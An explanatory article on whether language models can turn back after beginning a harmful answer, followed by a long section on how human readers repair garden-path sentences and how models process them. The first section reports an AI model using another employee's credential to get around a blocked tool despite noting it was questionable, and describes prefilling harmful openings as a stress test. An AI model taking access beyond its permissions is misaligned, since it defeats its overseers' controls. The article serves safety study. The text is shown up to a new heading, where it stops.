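# Can language models change course after they have begun a harmful response?

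## What counts as committing to a harmful answer, and as turning back?

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, basing each token on the text so far, including what it has already written. If the answer opens by agreeing to a request the model should have refused, the model writes the rest with that agreement as context. AI safety researchers study whether a model can then detect the harm and change course, and several groups have built methods meant to help it do so.

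### How a model writes

When a user sends a request, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. A selection rule then picks one token, either the likeliest or, more often, a random draw weighted by the probabilities. The chosen token joins the text so far, and the computation starts again. Engineers call this autoregressive generation. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) lays it out as a chain that runs from the token history to the model's internal state, then to the scores, the selection and the new token. For a request x and an answer of n tokens, the probability of the whole answer is a product:

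P(y₁, …, yₙ | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

A language model generates each token based on all the tokens before it, and no later step changes an earlier token. As Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024) write in *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, "there is no taking back tokens that have been generated". A model can write "scratch that", but the retracted words stay in its context and normally on the user's screen.

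A model's tendency to continue a response as it began goes back to pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a huge amount of existing text. Documents mostly continue as they began (a recipe remains a recipe). *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) points out that during pretraining a model never encounters the consequences of its own output, because it doesn't influence the text it is predicting.

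### What safety training adds

Developers then train the model further to behave as an assistant, and part of this training concerns safety. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. For harmful requests, the example is a refusal, an answer that declines to supply what the user asked for. Next, in preference training, people or other models judge which of two answers is better, and the training makes answers like the better one more likely. Refusals tend to begin with stock phrases. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 harmful instructions to Llama-2-7B-Chat, an open model from Meta, and 96.1% of its answers began with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

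Neither training on example answers nor preference training gives a model much practice at turning back halfway. Qi and colleagues explain that the people who write example answers have no natural reason to write one that starts to help and then refuses. Preference training scores answers that the model itself produces, and once the model has learned to open with a refusal, it hardly ever produces a harmful opening, so the training can rarely correct what follows one.

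### Commitment, detection and revision

A model can be said to have committed to a harmful answer when what it has already produced makes it more likely to continue than to turn back. Suppose someone has the model complete a half-finished answer a thousand times. The model has committed if 900 of the completions carry on with the harmful content and 100 break off, but not if 900 break off, even if the opening looks very bad.

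*The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) describes a way to find the point where a model commits to a harmful answer. In its example, a model answers a request for a joke with a toxic reply. At each token of the reply, the method takes the average toxicity of the possible continuations. This average is near 0 at the start, since released models mostly behave well, and near 1 at the end. The point of commitment, or fork, is the token where the average jumps, from 0.1 to 0.7 in the paper's schematic version.

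A single token can be enough to commit a model to a harmful answer. In *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026), researchers inserted a token that stood for either the harmful choice or refusal, then had the model act by making one tool call. The model took the harmful action about 98% of the time after a harmful token and about 3% of the time after a refusal token. This setup was unusually rigid because the model had only two possible actions and no room to change course before acting. A long prose answer offers many more places to turn back, so the 98% figure shouldn't be applied to ordinary conversation.

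Models also commit to a path on harmless tasks, which is partly what keeps their answers coherent. In an experiment reported in *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025), researchers cut off a small reasoning model's answers to multiple-choice exam questions at the 25th or the 200th token and had the model write a new continuation. Accuracy fell substantially at both points, which the researchers take as a sign that the model locks into a path. But lock-in alone cannot explain the drop, because a new continuation of the model's own text should be as accurate on average as the original if the sampling settings are the same and no answers were selected.

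None of this requires a hidden decision made in advance. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* describes a guessing game in which a user later asks the model which number it had picked. The model names one, but the number may not have been settled until that last token was selected. Similarly, a model's later statement that it had meant to refuse all along is poor evidence about its earlier state. Measurements taken at the time are better evidence, and some do show a kind of planning. G. and Lindsey found that assistant models, given an open-ended prompt, had largely narrowed down the topic of their reply before writing its first token.

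Detection is an internal or stated sign that the model has identified the harm, whether or not the model acts on it. The simplest way to look for this sign is to ask the model whether its answer is harmful. *MetaDefense* (2025) appends a short question to an unfinished answer and trains the model to reply with one word, "harmful" or "harmless". Researchers can also look for signs in the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally to produce each token.

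Revision is an actual change of course after detection, and a model can detect a problem without revising. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the models Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 describes a clear case of this from a simulated coding job. Mythos 5 had to submit a code change, but a security rule blocked the usual tool. It found another employee's access credential, wrote in its reasoning that using it would be "ethically questionable", wondered whether it should be doing this at all, and then used it. Anthropic also reports cases where a similar awareness appeared in the model's activations but not in its words.

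### Four ways to turn back

The most basic way to turn back is to stop before the harmful part of the answer is complete. Either the model or something outside it may end the answer. Anthropic runs Fable 5 with classifiers, separate programs that check for topics such as cybersecurity and biology and can hand the conversation to a less capable model. An outside stop like this can prevent harm, but it isn't evidence that the model itself can revise its answer.

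A model can also refuse after partial compliance, writing some of what the user wanted and then declining to go on. Refusal counts can mislead in such cases. One grading template in *Adaptive Steering and Remasking for Safe Generation in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) sorts answers into full compliance, full refusal and partial refusal, which is any mixture of the first two. An answer that stops after one vague sentence is therefore classed with one that gives nine steps out of ten and then apologises, even though the second leaves the user with nine steps. Under a scoring guide in the same paper, disclaimers and warnings should not, in most cases, change a score, which is sensible because they also leave the user with the content.

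A model corrects itself in view of the reader when it leaves the earlier text in place and adds a replacement. How much this helps depends on the kind of harm. If an answer gives the wrong dose of a medicine and the next sentence corrects it, a careful reader will learn the right dose. But if an answer gives working instructions for something dangerous, a reader can still use them after the model retracts them.

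Discarding takes the text away. Zhang and colleagues train models to produce a reset token, a special marker after which the model starts its answer again. The system then deletes everything before the marker from what the user receives, although the model still has the deleted text in its context while it writes the new version. The user is spared the harmful text only if the service hasn't already displayed it. (Diffusion language models, which fill in a passage over several passes, can blank out tokens and write them again, so they don't face the problem in quite this form.)

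An answer can also begin as a refusal and then turn harmful. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a model on harmful material and then gave it 110 harmful requests. For 68 of these, the model's initial preference for refusing scored between 0.6 and 0.9, yet 52 of those 68 answers went on to harmful content. The training had deliberately damaged the model, so this rate means little for ordinary systems. But the result shows that a refusal in the opening words doesn't guarantee that the rest of the answer will be safe, so anyone judging whether a model turned back has to read to the end.

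### Prefilling as a test

Well-trained models seldom start a harmful answer under observation, which makes recovery hard to study. Researchers get around this by prefilling, which means writing the start of the answer themselves and letting the model continue. The technique began as a convenience. Anthropic's help page for developers, *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, recommends it for skipping preambles or enforcing a format. In experiments, prefilling lets researchers choose how far into an answer the model takes over. Qi and colleagues supplied the first k tokens of a harmful answer, varied k, and recorded how often the rest was also harmful.

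In a prefilled test, the model being tested does not write the harmful opening of its response. In Qi and colleagues' experiment, a different model wrote it, a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo with its safeguards broken. The test therefore shows what a model does after a harmful opening presented as its own, which may differ from what it does after one it wrote itself.

There is good evidence that it matters whether a model wrote the text itself. G. and Lindsey had five assistant models process answers to the same 20 prompts, some their own and some by the other four. They measured entropy, which is low when a model puts nearly all its probability on one next token and high when it spreads it over many. Every model had its lowest entropy on its own answers. If the same holds for harmful text, a model may stick more firmly to a response it began itself than to one an experimenter began for it. Prefilled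 tests would then make recovery look easier than it is. However, the prompts were ordinary, so extending the result to harmful answers is a guess.

Some models can also sometimes tell that text inserted into their answers is not theirs. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with harmless questions of taste, such as whether a model prefers indie games or blockbusters, by inserting text that argued against the model's usual answer. When asked whether any of its earlier text had come from someone else, Claude Opus 4.5 flagged between 9% and 35% of the insertions, depending on their position, and raised no false alarms. It also often returned to its usual preference without flagging anything. Across all the models tested, the correlation between detecting the insertion and resisting it was only 0.08. The study tested whether models notice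 foreign text, which is different from noticing harm. Still, a model that abandons a prefilled harmful answer may be reacting to the unfamiliar wording or stance, and counting recoveries can't separate that from a reaction to the harm.

Limited access also restricts the test. Anthropic distinguishes between inserting a whole earlier turn into a conversation and inserting an unfinished turn for the model to finish. It calls the second method more powerful, but has not generally offered it to outside users since Claude Opus 4.6.

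### The comparison with misreading

People face a related problem when they read. In the sentence "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", most readers first take "the deer" to be the object of "hunted". That leaves "ran" without a subject, so they have to go back and read "the deer" as the subject of "ran", with "hunted" taking no object. Linguists call this a garden-path sentence, "ran" the disambiguating word, and the repair reanalysis. *When the LM misunderstood the human chuckled* (2025) offers three possible reasons for the difficulty, which may all be true: reanalysis is hard in itself, a deer is a plausible thing to hunt, and the verb "hunt" implies some quarry whether or not the sentence names one. Some readers repair the grammar but still believe that the man hunted the deer.

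In an invented example, a user wants help with something the model should decline. The answer opens with "Of course, here is an overview", gives a paragraph of generalities, and announces a first step. It then continues, "I'm going to stop here, because this could hurt someone." As in the previous case, an early commitment shapes what comes next, a later point shows that the commitment was wrong, and part of the original course may remain after the correction.

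The comparison with a reader is imperfect. The reader's first interpretation is private, but the model has already written the opening of its answer. The reader also made a reasonable guess from misleading evidence, whereas the model may have had every sign of harm in the request from the start. Most importantly, somebody else wrote "ran", and the reader is bound to reach it. A model partway through an answer often gets no such word from outside, so it has to produce the turning point itself, when its own text makes continuing more likely.

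The comparison is a framework to test, not an established theory. It is useful because it separates noticing an error from repairing it, so experiments can investigate under what conditions detection leads to revision. For a model that writes token by token, part of the answer follows from the mechanism. An internal sign of harm can change the course of an answer only if it changes the probabilities of later tokens enough that the model selects one that begins to turn back.

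## How do people recover from a sentence they have misread?

Garden-path sentences let psychologists study how readers notice a misreading separately from how they repair it, because the experimenter chooses the exact word at which the reader's interpretation fails. Researchers can measure what readers do at that word, then ask them at the end what they think the sentence means. Readers usually slow down as soon as they reach the contradiction, yet many finish the sentence still believing part of the wrong meaning.

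### Three ways to misread a sentence

The sentence "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods" misleads readers because "hunt" can be used with or without an object and no comma follows "hunted". To recover, the reader has to both make "the deer" the subject of "ran" and stop treating it as the object of "hunted".

In "The student knew the answer was wrong", readers can take "the answer" as the object of "knew" until they reach "was". That word shows that "the answer" is the subject of a smaller clause, "the answer was wrong", and that the whole clause is what the student knew. The repair is slight because "the answer" is still part of what the student knew, so readers may not notice making it.

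"The horse raced past the barn fell" is the classic hard case. Up to "barn", the words form a complete sentence about a horse that ran, which leaves "fell" without a subject. In the grammatical reading, "raced past the barn" is short for "that was raced past the barn", so someone raced the horse past the barn and the horse fell. Linguists call the shortened clause a reduced relative.

The three constructions differ in difficulty in a consistent order. Zhou, Stanojević and Hale (2026), in *Syntactic Belief Update as the Driver of Garden Path Processing Difficulty*, work with reading times that other researchers collected from 2,000 people, and the examples share an ending, which makes them easy to compare:

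- "The girl found the lamb remained relatively calm" ("the lamb" looks like an object but is the subject of an embedded clause)
- "When the girl attacked the lamb remained relatively calm" ("the lamb" looks like an object but is the subject of the main clause)
- "The girl fed the lamb remained relatively calm" ("fed" looks like the main verb but belongs to a reduced relative)

Each sentence had an unambiguous version, such as "The girl found that the lamb remained relatively calm". Readers took longer over the last three words of the ambiguous version, and the difference was smallest with "found", larger with "attacked" and largest with "fed".

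Readers can also mistake the meaning of a word. *Recovery from Misinterpretations* (2020) used sentences such as "The ball was crowded", where "ball" turns out to mean a dance. Most research on recovery, however, deals with grammar.

### Where readers slow down and look back

In *Making and Correcting Errors during Sentence Comprehension*, Frazier and Rayner (1982) recorded the eye movements of 16 students as they read sentences such as "Since Jay always jogs a mile seems like a short distance to him". For comparison, other students read a version with "this" before "seems", in which "a mile" really is the object of "jogs". A second set of sentences resembled "The student knew the answer was wrong". None of the sentences contained commas, because a comma would have revealed the structure.

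The researchers expected readers to follow two habits. Under late closure, a reader attaches each new word to the current phrase or clause if the grammar allows it. Under minimal attachment, a reader builds the simplest structure that fits. Both habits lead readers to take "a mile" as an object at first.

Students took longer to read the misleading versions, mainly when the ambiguous phrase was long. With "a mile and a half", they spent 68 milliseconds per letter on the misleading version and 50 on the other. With "a mile", they spent 57 and 55.

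Readers slowed down as soon as they reached the disambiguating words. Reading consists of short pauses of the eye, called fixations, with jumps between them. In the long misleading sentences, the last fixation before the disambiguating words averaged 236 milliseconds and the first fixation on them averaged 301. Readers didn't read the ambiguous phrase more slowly than the words before it, which suggests that they hadn't noticed the ambiguity.

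Frazier and Rayner then looked at where readers' eyes went after they hit a contradiction. The records suggested that readers used the nature of the error to work out its source and went straight there, which the researchers called selective reanalysis. In misleading sentences like the one about Jay, 62% of backward eye movements landed in the ambiguous phrase. Readers rarely returned to the start of a sentence before reaching its end, and there was no sign that they worked backwards through it, checking each earlier decision.

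However, the ambiguous phrase also drew 50% of the backward movements in the versions that did not mislead. The stronger evidence for selective reanalysis is therefore that readers looked back more often in the misleading versions, which accounted for 70% of the backward movements in this set.

Readers also recovered in other ways. Sometimes a reader paused for longer on the disambiguating words and went on without looking back, apparently having repaired the sentence from memory. At other times, readers continued with long fixations and tiny eye movements, reached the end, and began again. Frazier and Rayner called this pattern "chaos" and saw it most in three of the 16 students. These readers had detected a problem but seemed not to know what it was.

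### One reading or several?

Frazier and Rayner concluded that people hold one reading at a time and repair it if it fails. The ambiguous phrase did not slow the students down, as it should have if they had been working out both structures at once. Nor did the disambiguating words slow them in every version, as they should have if the students had been putting off the decision. But the researchers acknowledged that they had tested only the simplest forms of these alternatives, and that a more elaborate theory might fit the same data.

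Levy (2007), in *Expectation-based syntactic comprehension*, offers such a theory. In this account a reader entertains many possible analyses in parallel, each with its own probability, and each new word shifts the probabilities. A word is hard to read to the extent that it forces a large shift. Levy shows that the size of the shift equals a quantity that John Hale had already proposed in 2001 as a measure of difficulty, the word's surprisal:

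surprisal(word) = −log₂ P(word | the words before it)

Surprisal is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. A word that was certain to come next has a surprisal of 0 bits, a word with a probability of 1/2 has 1 bit, and each further halving of the probability adds 1 bit.

Some invented numbers show how this works for the deer. Suppose that after "While the man hunted the deer", a reader gives a probability of 15/16 to the reading in which the man hunts the deer and 1/16 to the reading in which "the deer" begins a new clause. The word "ran" cannot come next under the hunting reading. Under the new-clause reading, it has a probability of 1/32. The overall probability of "ran" is then:

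P(ran) = (15/16 × 0) + (1/16 × 1/32) = 1/512

The surprisal of "ran" is 9 bits. If a comma after "hunted" had ruled out the hunting reading, the probability of "ran" would have been 1/32 and its surprisal 5 bits, so the garden path adds 4 bits.

Levy's proof that surprisal equals the shift in probabilities takes only a few steps. An analysis, in this proof, is a complete sentence together with its structure. When a new word arrives, some analyses drop out because they don't contain that word at that point. The rest keep their proportions to one another but have to add up to 1 again, so each grows by the same factor, 1/P(word). For "ran" this factor is 512. The standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another, the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence, is here the average logarithm of that factor:

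D(after ‖ before) = Σ after(T) × log₂ [after(T) / before(T)] = log₂ [1 / P(word)] = −log₂ P(word)

The sum runs over every analysis T that is still possible. Two theories of grammar that give the same word probabilities must therefore predict the same reading difficulty, however different their structures are. Levy calls surprisal a "causal bottleneck" for this reason.

Surprisal predicts reading times well for ordinary text but does worse on garden paths. Researchers now usually calculate it from language models' word probabilities. *Revisiting Real-Time Digging-In Effects* (Maina-Kilaas and Levy, 2026) used 16 models to calculate surprisal for sentences like the one about the deer. The predicted slowdown was about a third of the human one in one reading task and less than a fifth in another. Surprisal also gets the order of difficulty wrong. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, it made the "fed"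 sentences about as hard as the "found" sentences, although people find the "fed" sentences much harder. The theory could still be right, because it concerns the reader's own expectations, which a language model may estimate badly for such rare constructions. Testing this would require measuring those expectations in another way.

Zhou and colleagues instead propose that garden-path difficulty depends only on how much the reader's beliefs about the structure change, which they call the syntactic belief update. Surprisal combines this change with the difficulty of predicting the particular word. In the invented example, 4 of the 9 bits come from the change in structure, as the probability of the new-clause reading rises from 1/16 to 1. The other 5 bits would be there even if the reader had expected a new clause, because "ran" is only one of many verbs that could follow "the deer".

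To measure it, they trained a parser, a program that assigns grammatical structure, to give a probability to every possible structure of a partly hidden sentence. In "The old man the boat", for example, readers expect "man" to be a noun until "the" reveals it as a verb (the old people crew the boat). The parser first processes "The old man" with the other words hidden, then "The old man the". A formula compares the two sets of probabilities:

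D_α(p ‖ q) = [1 / (α − 1)] × log Σ p(x) × [p(x) / q(x)]^(α − 1)

Here q(x) is the probability of structure x before the new word and p(x) is its probability afterwards. The number α sets how much weight the most likely structures receive, and the formula becomes the KL divergence as α approaches 1.

Only the belief update, among the measures the researchers compared, put all three constructions in the right order. Like the others, it underestimated the size of the slowdown. It was also no better at predicting which sentences within a construction would be hardest, so most of its advantage comes from ranking three categories, which random guessing would get right one time in six. The choice of grammar also mattered, because a more common way of drawing the structures often failed to match the human pattern.

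The fit improved as α rose, which means that readers were sensitive to changes among the most likely structures and much less sensitive to changes among the rest. Zhou and colleagues suggest that people may not keep unlikely structures in mind. This would bring the rival accounts closer, because a reader who keeps only two or three candidates will often have dropped the correct one by the time it is needed and will have to rebuild it, much as Frazier and Rayner supposed.

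### What makes repair easier or harder

Some words that contradict a reader's interpretation reveal more about the mistake than others do. Frazier and Rayner used this difference to explain why "The horse raced past the barn fell" is so hard, though they did not test that sentence. In "The student knew the answer was wrong", the reader reaches "was", needs a subject for it, and finds "the answer" right beside it. In the horse sentence, the reader also needs a subject for "fell", but no phrase is available in the structure built so far. The mistake was treating "raced" as the main verb several words earlier, but nothing about "fell" points there, so the reader looks for a place to attach "fell" instead.

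Earlier words can also prepare the reader for a correction. Half of the sentences in the Jay set began with a word such as "since" or "while", which guarantees that another clause with its own subject will follow. The other half strung clauses together without such a warning, as in "John was hitting Jack was pitching". In the misleading versions with long ambiguous phrases, students spent 79 milliseconds per letter on the disambiguating words with the warning and 113 without it. The corresponding figures for the versions that didn't mislead were 59 and 57.

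A third influence is how long the reader has held the wrong reading. Ferreira and Henderson (1991), in *Recovery from Misanalyses of Garden-Path Sentences*, showed students sentences one word at a time, a quarter of a second per word, and asked whether each sentence was grammatical. All the garden-path sentences were grammatical, so a "no" suggested that the student had failed to find the right structure. For "After the Martians invaded the town was evacuated", students said yes 69% of the time. When the researchers lengthened "the town" to "the town that the city bordered", the figure fell to 18%. Added length also reduced "yes" answers for sentences that needed no reanalysis, but by much less, from 82% to 64%.

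The difference came from the position of the noun, not the number of words. Ferreira and Henderson compared "While the boy scratched the big and hairy dog yawned loudly" with a version containing "the dog that Sally hates". Both phrases are five words long, but students accepted the sentence 51% of the time with the adjectives and only 24% with "that Sally hates". A reader can't decide that the boy scratched the dog until reaching "dog". In "the big and hairy dog", the contradiction comes immediately afterwards, whereas in "the dog that Sally hates" the reader holds the wrong idea for three more words. A follow-up with "the dog that is hairy" gave nearly the same result, 51% against 29%. Grammatical complexity made no difference when length was equal.

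Ferreira and Henderson's explanation starts from the verb. A person who reads "scratched" briefly has two patterns available, one with only someone who scratches and one with both a scratcher and a thing scratched. If the reader chooses the second pattern, the first fades, and the longer it fades, the harder it is to recover. They admit that a purely grammatical account would also fit, since a phrase may become harder to detach the longer it has been in the wrong place.

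Extra time and the chance to reread helped little with garden-path sentences. In another of their experiments, students uncovered the words at their own pace, and all the earlier words stayed on the screen. Acceptance of the sentences that needed no reanalysis rose, from 64% to 80% for the long ones. Acceptance of the garden-path sentences barely changed, going from 69% to 72% for the short ones and from 18% to 17% for the long ones. The researchers did not record whether students looked back, so this isn't a direct test of rereading. It does show that having the earlier words in view and time to consider them is not enough if the reader doesn't see what went wrong.

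Repair also requires the reader to suppress an interpretation that already makes sense. Young children often fail at this. John Trueswell and colleagues reported in 1999 that five-year-olds, told to "put the frog on the napkin in the box", often moved the frog to an empty napkin. The frog was already on a napkin, and "on the napkin" was meant to identify it, but the children still took the napkin to be the destination. Adults rarely made this mistake. A common explanation is that cognitive control, the ability to override a response that comes easily, is still developing at that age.

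### Does a wrong reading harden with time?

Ferreira and Henderson's results suggest that readers become more committed to a wrong reading the longer it goes unchallenged. Psycholinguists call this digging in. Whitney Tabor and Sean Hutchins argued for it in 2004 with a model in which each possible structure has a self-reinforcing level of activation. A structure that gets ahead keeps gaining, so a later contradiction is harder to recover from. Surprisal theory predicts no such effect unless the words that delay the contradiction also change what the reader expects next.

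Maina-Kilaas and Levy retested the claim in 2026 with sentences such as "Before the recruiters could adapt the policy changed". A long version replaced "the policy" with "the policy for hiring", and unambiguous versions put a comma after "adapt" or gave it its own object. If commitments harden, the slowdown at "changed" should be greater in the long version. Tabor and Hutchins had always put the disambiguating word at the end of the sentence, where readers also pause to put the whole meaning together, so Maina-Kilaas and Levy added endings such as "for a second time" to some sentences so that this word no longer came last.

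The researchers ran two experiments. In the first, 167 people saw two words at each step and picked the one that could continue the sentence. In the second, 225 people pressed a key to reveal one word at a time while the other words stayed hidden. The researchers counted an effect as significant only if their analysis gave it a probability above 97.5% of lying in one direction. Neither experiment showed significant digging in. When the critical word ended the sentence, longer phrases tended to be harder to repair, with probabilities of 97.4% and 92.6%. When more words followed, longer phrases tended to be slightly easier to repair.

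This result weakens the case that digging in happens word by word, but doesn't settle it. The analysis did not firmly establish that the position of the critical word makes a difference (the probability was 96.6%), and only eight of the 30 sentences in the first experiment ended with that word. An older study by Frazier and Rayner, in which nearly all the disambiguating words came before the end of the sentence, also supports word-by-word digging in. When students first read those words after a long ambiguous phrase, they took 54 milliseconds per letter in the misleading version and 40 in the other. After a short phrase, they took 41 and 47 respectively. Digging in predicts this pattern, but the data come from 16 readers, and Frazier and Rayner report no separate test of the pattern.

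The timing of the measurements may explain part of the disagreement. Ferreira and Henderson asked for a judgment after the sentence ended, and Maina-Kilaas and Levy note that the best evidence for digging in comes from such judgments. Readers who have committed to a misreading for longer may detect the contradiction just as easily but be less likely to complete the repair.

### What remains after the repair

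A reader who gets past "ran" and reports no difficulty may still have misunderstood the sentence. Christianson, Hollingworth and colleagues (2001), in *Thematic Roles Assigned along the Garden Path Linger*, tested this by asking a simple question after each sentence, such as "Did the man hunt the deer?" The sentence states only that he hunted, so the grammatically correct answer is no. Participants also rated their confidence from 1 to 4.

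Some people will say yes without having misread the sentence, because it is reasonable to guess that a man hunting near a deer is hunting the deer. The researchers used control sentences that don't mislead to estimate how often people make this guess. Some gave the man a different animal to hunt ("While the man hunted the pheasant the deer ran into the woods"), some reversed the order of the clauses, and some added a comma.

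The last two experiments went further by using verbs such as "dress", "bathe" and "shave". When these verbs have no object, they mean that people do the action to themselves. In "While Anna dressed the baby spit up on the bed", Anna must be dressing herself, and no reasonable guess leads from there to her dressing the baby. The percentages of wrong "yes" answers in the five experiments were as follows:

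| Experiment and type of verb | Control sentence | "Yes" after garden path | "Yes" after control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a: ordinary verbs, one word at a time | Another object | 47.6% | 26.2% |
| 1b: ordinary verbs, whole sentence shown | Another object | 36.1% | 13.5% |
| 2: ordinary verbs | Clauses reversed | 62.1% | 49.2% |
| 3a: ordinary verbs | Clauses reversed | 75.0% | 49.0% |
| 3a: "dress", "bathe" and similar | Clauses reversed | 65.6% | 12.5% |
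| 3b: ordinary verbs | Comma added | 71.9% | 41.7% |
| 3b: "dress", "bathe" and similar | Comma added | 57.3% | 11.5% |

Guesswork accounts for much of the error with ordinary verbs. In experiment 2, nearly half the answers were wrong even when the sentence could not mislead. Verbs like "dress" provide the best evidence, because readers made few errors on the control sentences and about five times as many on the garden-path sentences. The two experiments with these verbs had only 16 participants each, but their results were almost the same.

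People were about as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones. In experiment 1a, after plausible garden paths, confidence in a wrong "yes" averaged about 3.2 out of 4. Seeing the whole sentence at once reduced errors overall, but it left the cost of the garden path almost unchanged: 21 percentage points above the control with single words and 23 with the whole sentence. (The participants were told not to reread before going on to the question.)

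The meaning of the rest of the sentence also mattered. In some versions the deer "paced in the zoo", where nobody would be hunting it. In experiment 1b, this ending cut wrong answers for short sentences from 28.6% to 11.1%, about the same as for the control. But with the longer phrase "the deer that was brown and graceful", 31.4% still said that the deer in the zoo was being hunted. Readers found the misreading harder to drop when they had held it for longer, even when the ending made it absurd.

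Most of these readers had noticed the problem. In experiment 2, the researchers sometimes asked about the other half of the sentence. After "As Harry chewed the steak that was brown and juicy fell to the floor", 85% correctly said that the steak fell to the floor. But when asked whether Harry chewed the steak, 73% said yes. Each person answered only one question about a given sentence, so the answers don't directly show anyone holding both beliefs. But if the question did not affect how people had read the sentence, at least 58% of readings must have combined the two, because 85% and 73% add up to 158%. Asking only whether the steak fell would have made recovery look nearly complete.

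Christianson and colleagues explain these lingering misinterpretations as incomplete repair. They build on an account by Janet Dean Fodor and Atsu Inoue in which repair has two steps. In the first, called stealing, the reader takes "the deer" away from "hunted" because "ran" needs a subject. In the second, called Adjust, the reader should change "hunted" into a verb without an object. If the reader stops early, "the deer" becomes the subject of "ran" but also remains, in effect, the object of "hunted", and the sentence still feels finished.

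Another explanation is that readers complete the repair but still remember what they first understood. By the time they reach "ran", they have already formed the idea that the man hunted the deer, and correcting their analysis of the grammar may not erase it. Christianson and colleagues cite some support from studies of longer texts, in which people read a story containing a claim and then a correction, but the claim continued to influence them.

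Christianson and colleagues raise two objections to the memory explanation, neither of them decisive. They argue that if a correct and an incorrect interpretation were competing, the more recent one should have an advantage, and people should feel less sure of their answers. But the first meaning may be easier to recall because it is more plausible, and people can be confident about a memory without being aware of a competing one. Their argument from verbs like "dress" is stronger, but it applies to a narrower version of the explanation, in which the reader merges two compatible meanings. The meanings can merge for "hunt", because hunting a deer is a way of hunting something, but not for "dress", because dressing a baby is not a way of dressing oneself. A reader could still remember both meanings without merging them.

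The yes-or-no question cannot separate the two explanations, because people will say that Anna dressed the baby both when they haven't finished repairing their misreading and when they have repaired it but still remember it. The question may even revive that memory by stating the wrong idea, although it can't be the only cause, since people gave few wrong answers to the same question after the control sentences. To tell the explanations apart, researchers need evidence, independent of the reader's memory, about the grammatical structure the reader has built by the end of the sentence.

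## Do language models revise a misreading as people do?

Researchers can collect evidence from language models that they cannot get from people. They can stop a model after any word, ask it a question, read its activations, and alter those activations to see what depends on them. In experiments so far, models usually register the contradiction in a garden-path sentence, but many still answer questions and continue the text as if part of the first reading were correct.

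### What a model recomputes and what it keeps

Nearly all chatbots run on a transformer, a kind of neural network that processes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer gives the token a state, a long list of numbers that encodes what the network has computed about it so far. To compute a state, the network uses an operation called attention, which draws information from the states of other tokens in the layer below. Left-to-right models limit attention to the token itself and the tokens before it. For token i at layer l:

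hᵢ⁽ˡ⁾ = f(h₁⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾, h₂⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾, …, hᵢ⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾)

Later tokens do not appear in this formula, so adding a word to a text does not change the states of the earlier words. *Sequence Repetition Enhances Token Embeddings and Improves Sequence Labeling* (2026) presents the attention weights as a square table in which every entry above the diagonal is zero.

In the sentence about the deer, the model computes its states for "the deer" when it has read only "While the man hunted the deer", which suggests that the man is hunting the deer. When it reads "ran", it can attend to "hunted" and "the deer" and compute that the deer did the running, but this result goes into the states of "ran" and the words after it. The states of "the deer" do not change. Ding points out in *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses* (2026) that they are identical to the states of the same words in "While the man hunted the deer it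 ran into the woods", where the man does hunt the deer.

A left-to-right model can therefore revise a reading only through what it computes afterwards. For later words, it can use the corrected states, the old ones, or both, and the architecture alone doesn't determine which.

A confused reader can look back at the earlier words. The nearest equivalent for a model is a second copy of the text. *Read Before You Think* (2025) explains that this can help because a model processes each word using only the text before it, so words in the second copy can draw on the whole of the first. *Lost in the Prompt Order* (2026) measured the effect with multiple-choice questions in which the answer options came before the passage, so the model's states for the options held no information from the passage. Repeating the options after the passage raised accuracy by 8.2% on average. However, according to *PARTREP*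 (2026), repeating a whole prompt doubles the memory needed for stored states and quadruples the computation needed for attention. Its method keeps most of the benefit by repeating only the tokens that were hardest to predict.

### Surprise at the disambiguating word

Some models, such as BERT, learn by filling in blanks and see the words on both sides of each blank, instead of working from left to right. Baitalik and Datta (2026), in *Garden Path Recovery in Causal and Masked Language Models*, compared the two designs on 100 pairs of English sentences, each made up of a garden-path sentence and a close match that doesn't mislead. They measured how much higher the surprisal of the disambiguating word was in the garden-path version. The difference averaged 3.09 in left-to-right models and 1.32 in models that see both sides. For sentences like the one about the deer, the averages were 6.18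 and 2.51.

Baitalik and Datta warn that the two scales are not comparable. In a left-to-right model, the surprisal of "ran" depends only on the words before it. For the other models, the researchers hid "ran" and scored it using the words on both sides, including "into the woods". Those words make a verb of motion easy to predict, whether or not the model has parsed the sentence correctly. The models also divide words into tokens differently. The difference between 3.09 and 1.32 therefore doesn't show that one design recovers better than the other.

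The comparison also rests on a few small, old models. After checks for faulty scores, the only left-to-right models remaining were GPT-2 and a larger version of it, both from 2019. Among the other models, DeBERTa alone lowers the average for the deer-type sentences from 3.8 to 2.5. It averaged −0.15 on these sentences, while BERT and a relative of it called RoBERTa averaged 3.33 and 4.33.

Surprisal jumps when a word conflicts with what the model expected, so it measures the detection of a misreading more than its repair. This may be why it underestimates how much people slow down. For sentences such as "The girl fed the lamb remained calm", GPT-2's surprisal predicts a slowdown of about 8 milliseconds, but people slow down by more than 300.

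Timkey, Dillon and Linzen (2026), in *Why are language models less surprised than humans?*, tested whether models are simply better than people at keeping alternative readings open. They used models that build explicit grammatical structures and varied how many a model could keep at once, from 1 to 1,000. Smaller limits generally increased the predicted slowdown, but it stayed far smaller than people's even when the researchers removed every structure that fitted the correct reading. They suggest that human readers carry out a separate step of reanalysis. They also cite an earlier eye-tracking study in which surprisal accounted for the slowdown when readers did not look back, but greatly underestimated how often they looked back.

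*An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects* (2026) argues that surprisal from other language models can explain the slowdown, while accepting that the usual models predict only a tenth to a thirtieth of it. If so, reading times alone would give no reason to assume a separate repair step. They would still not show what readers believe at the end of the sentence.

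### Two readings at once

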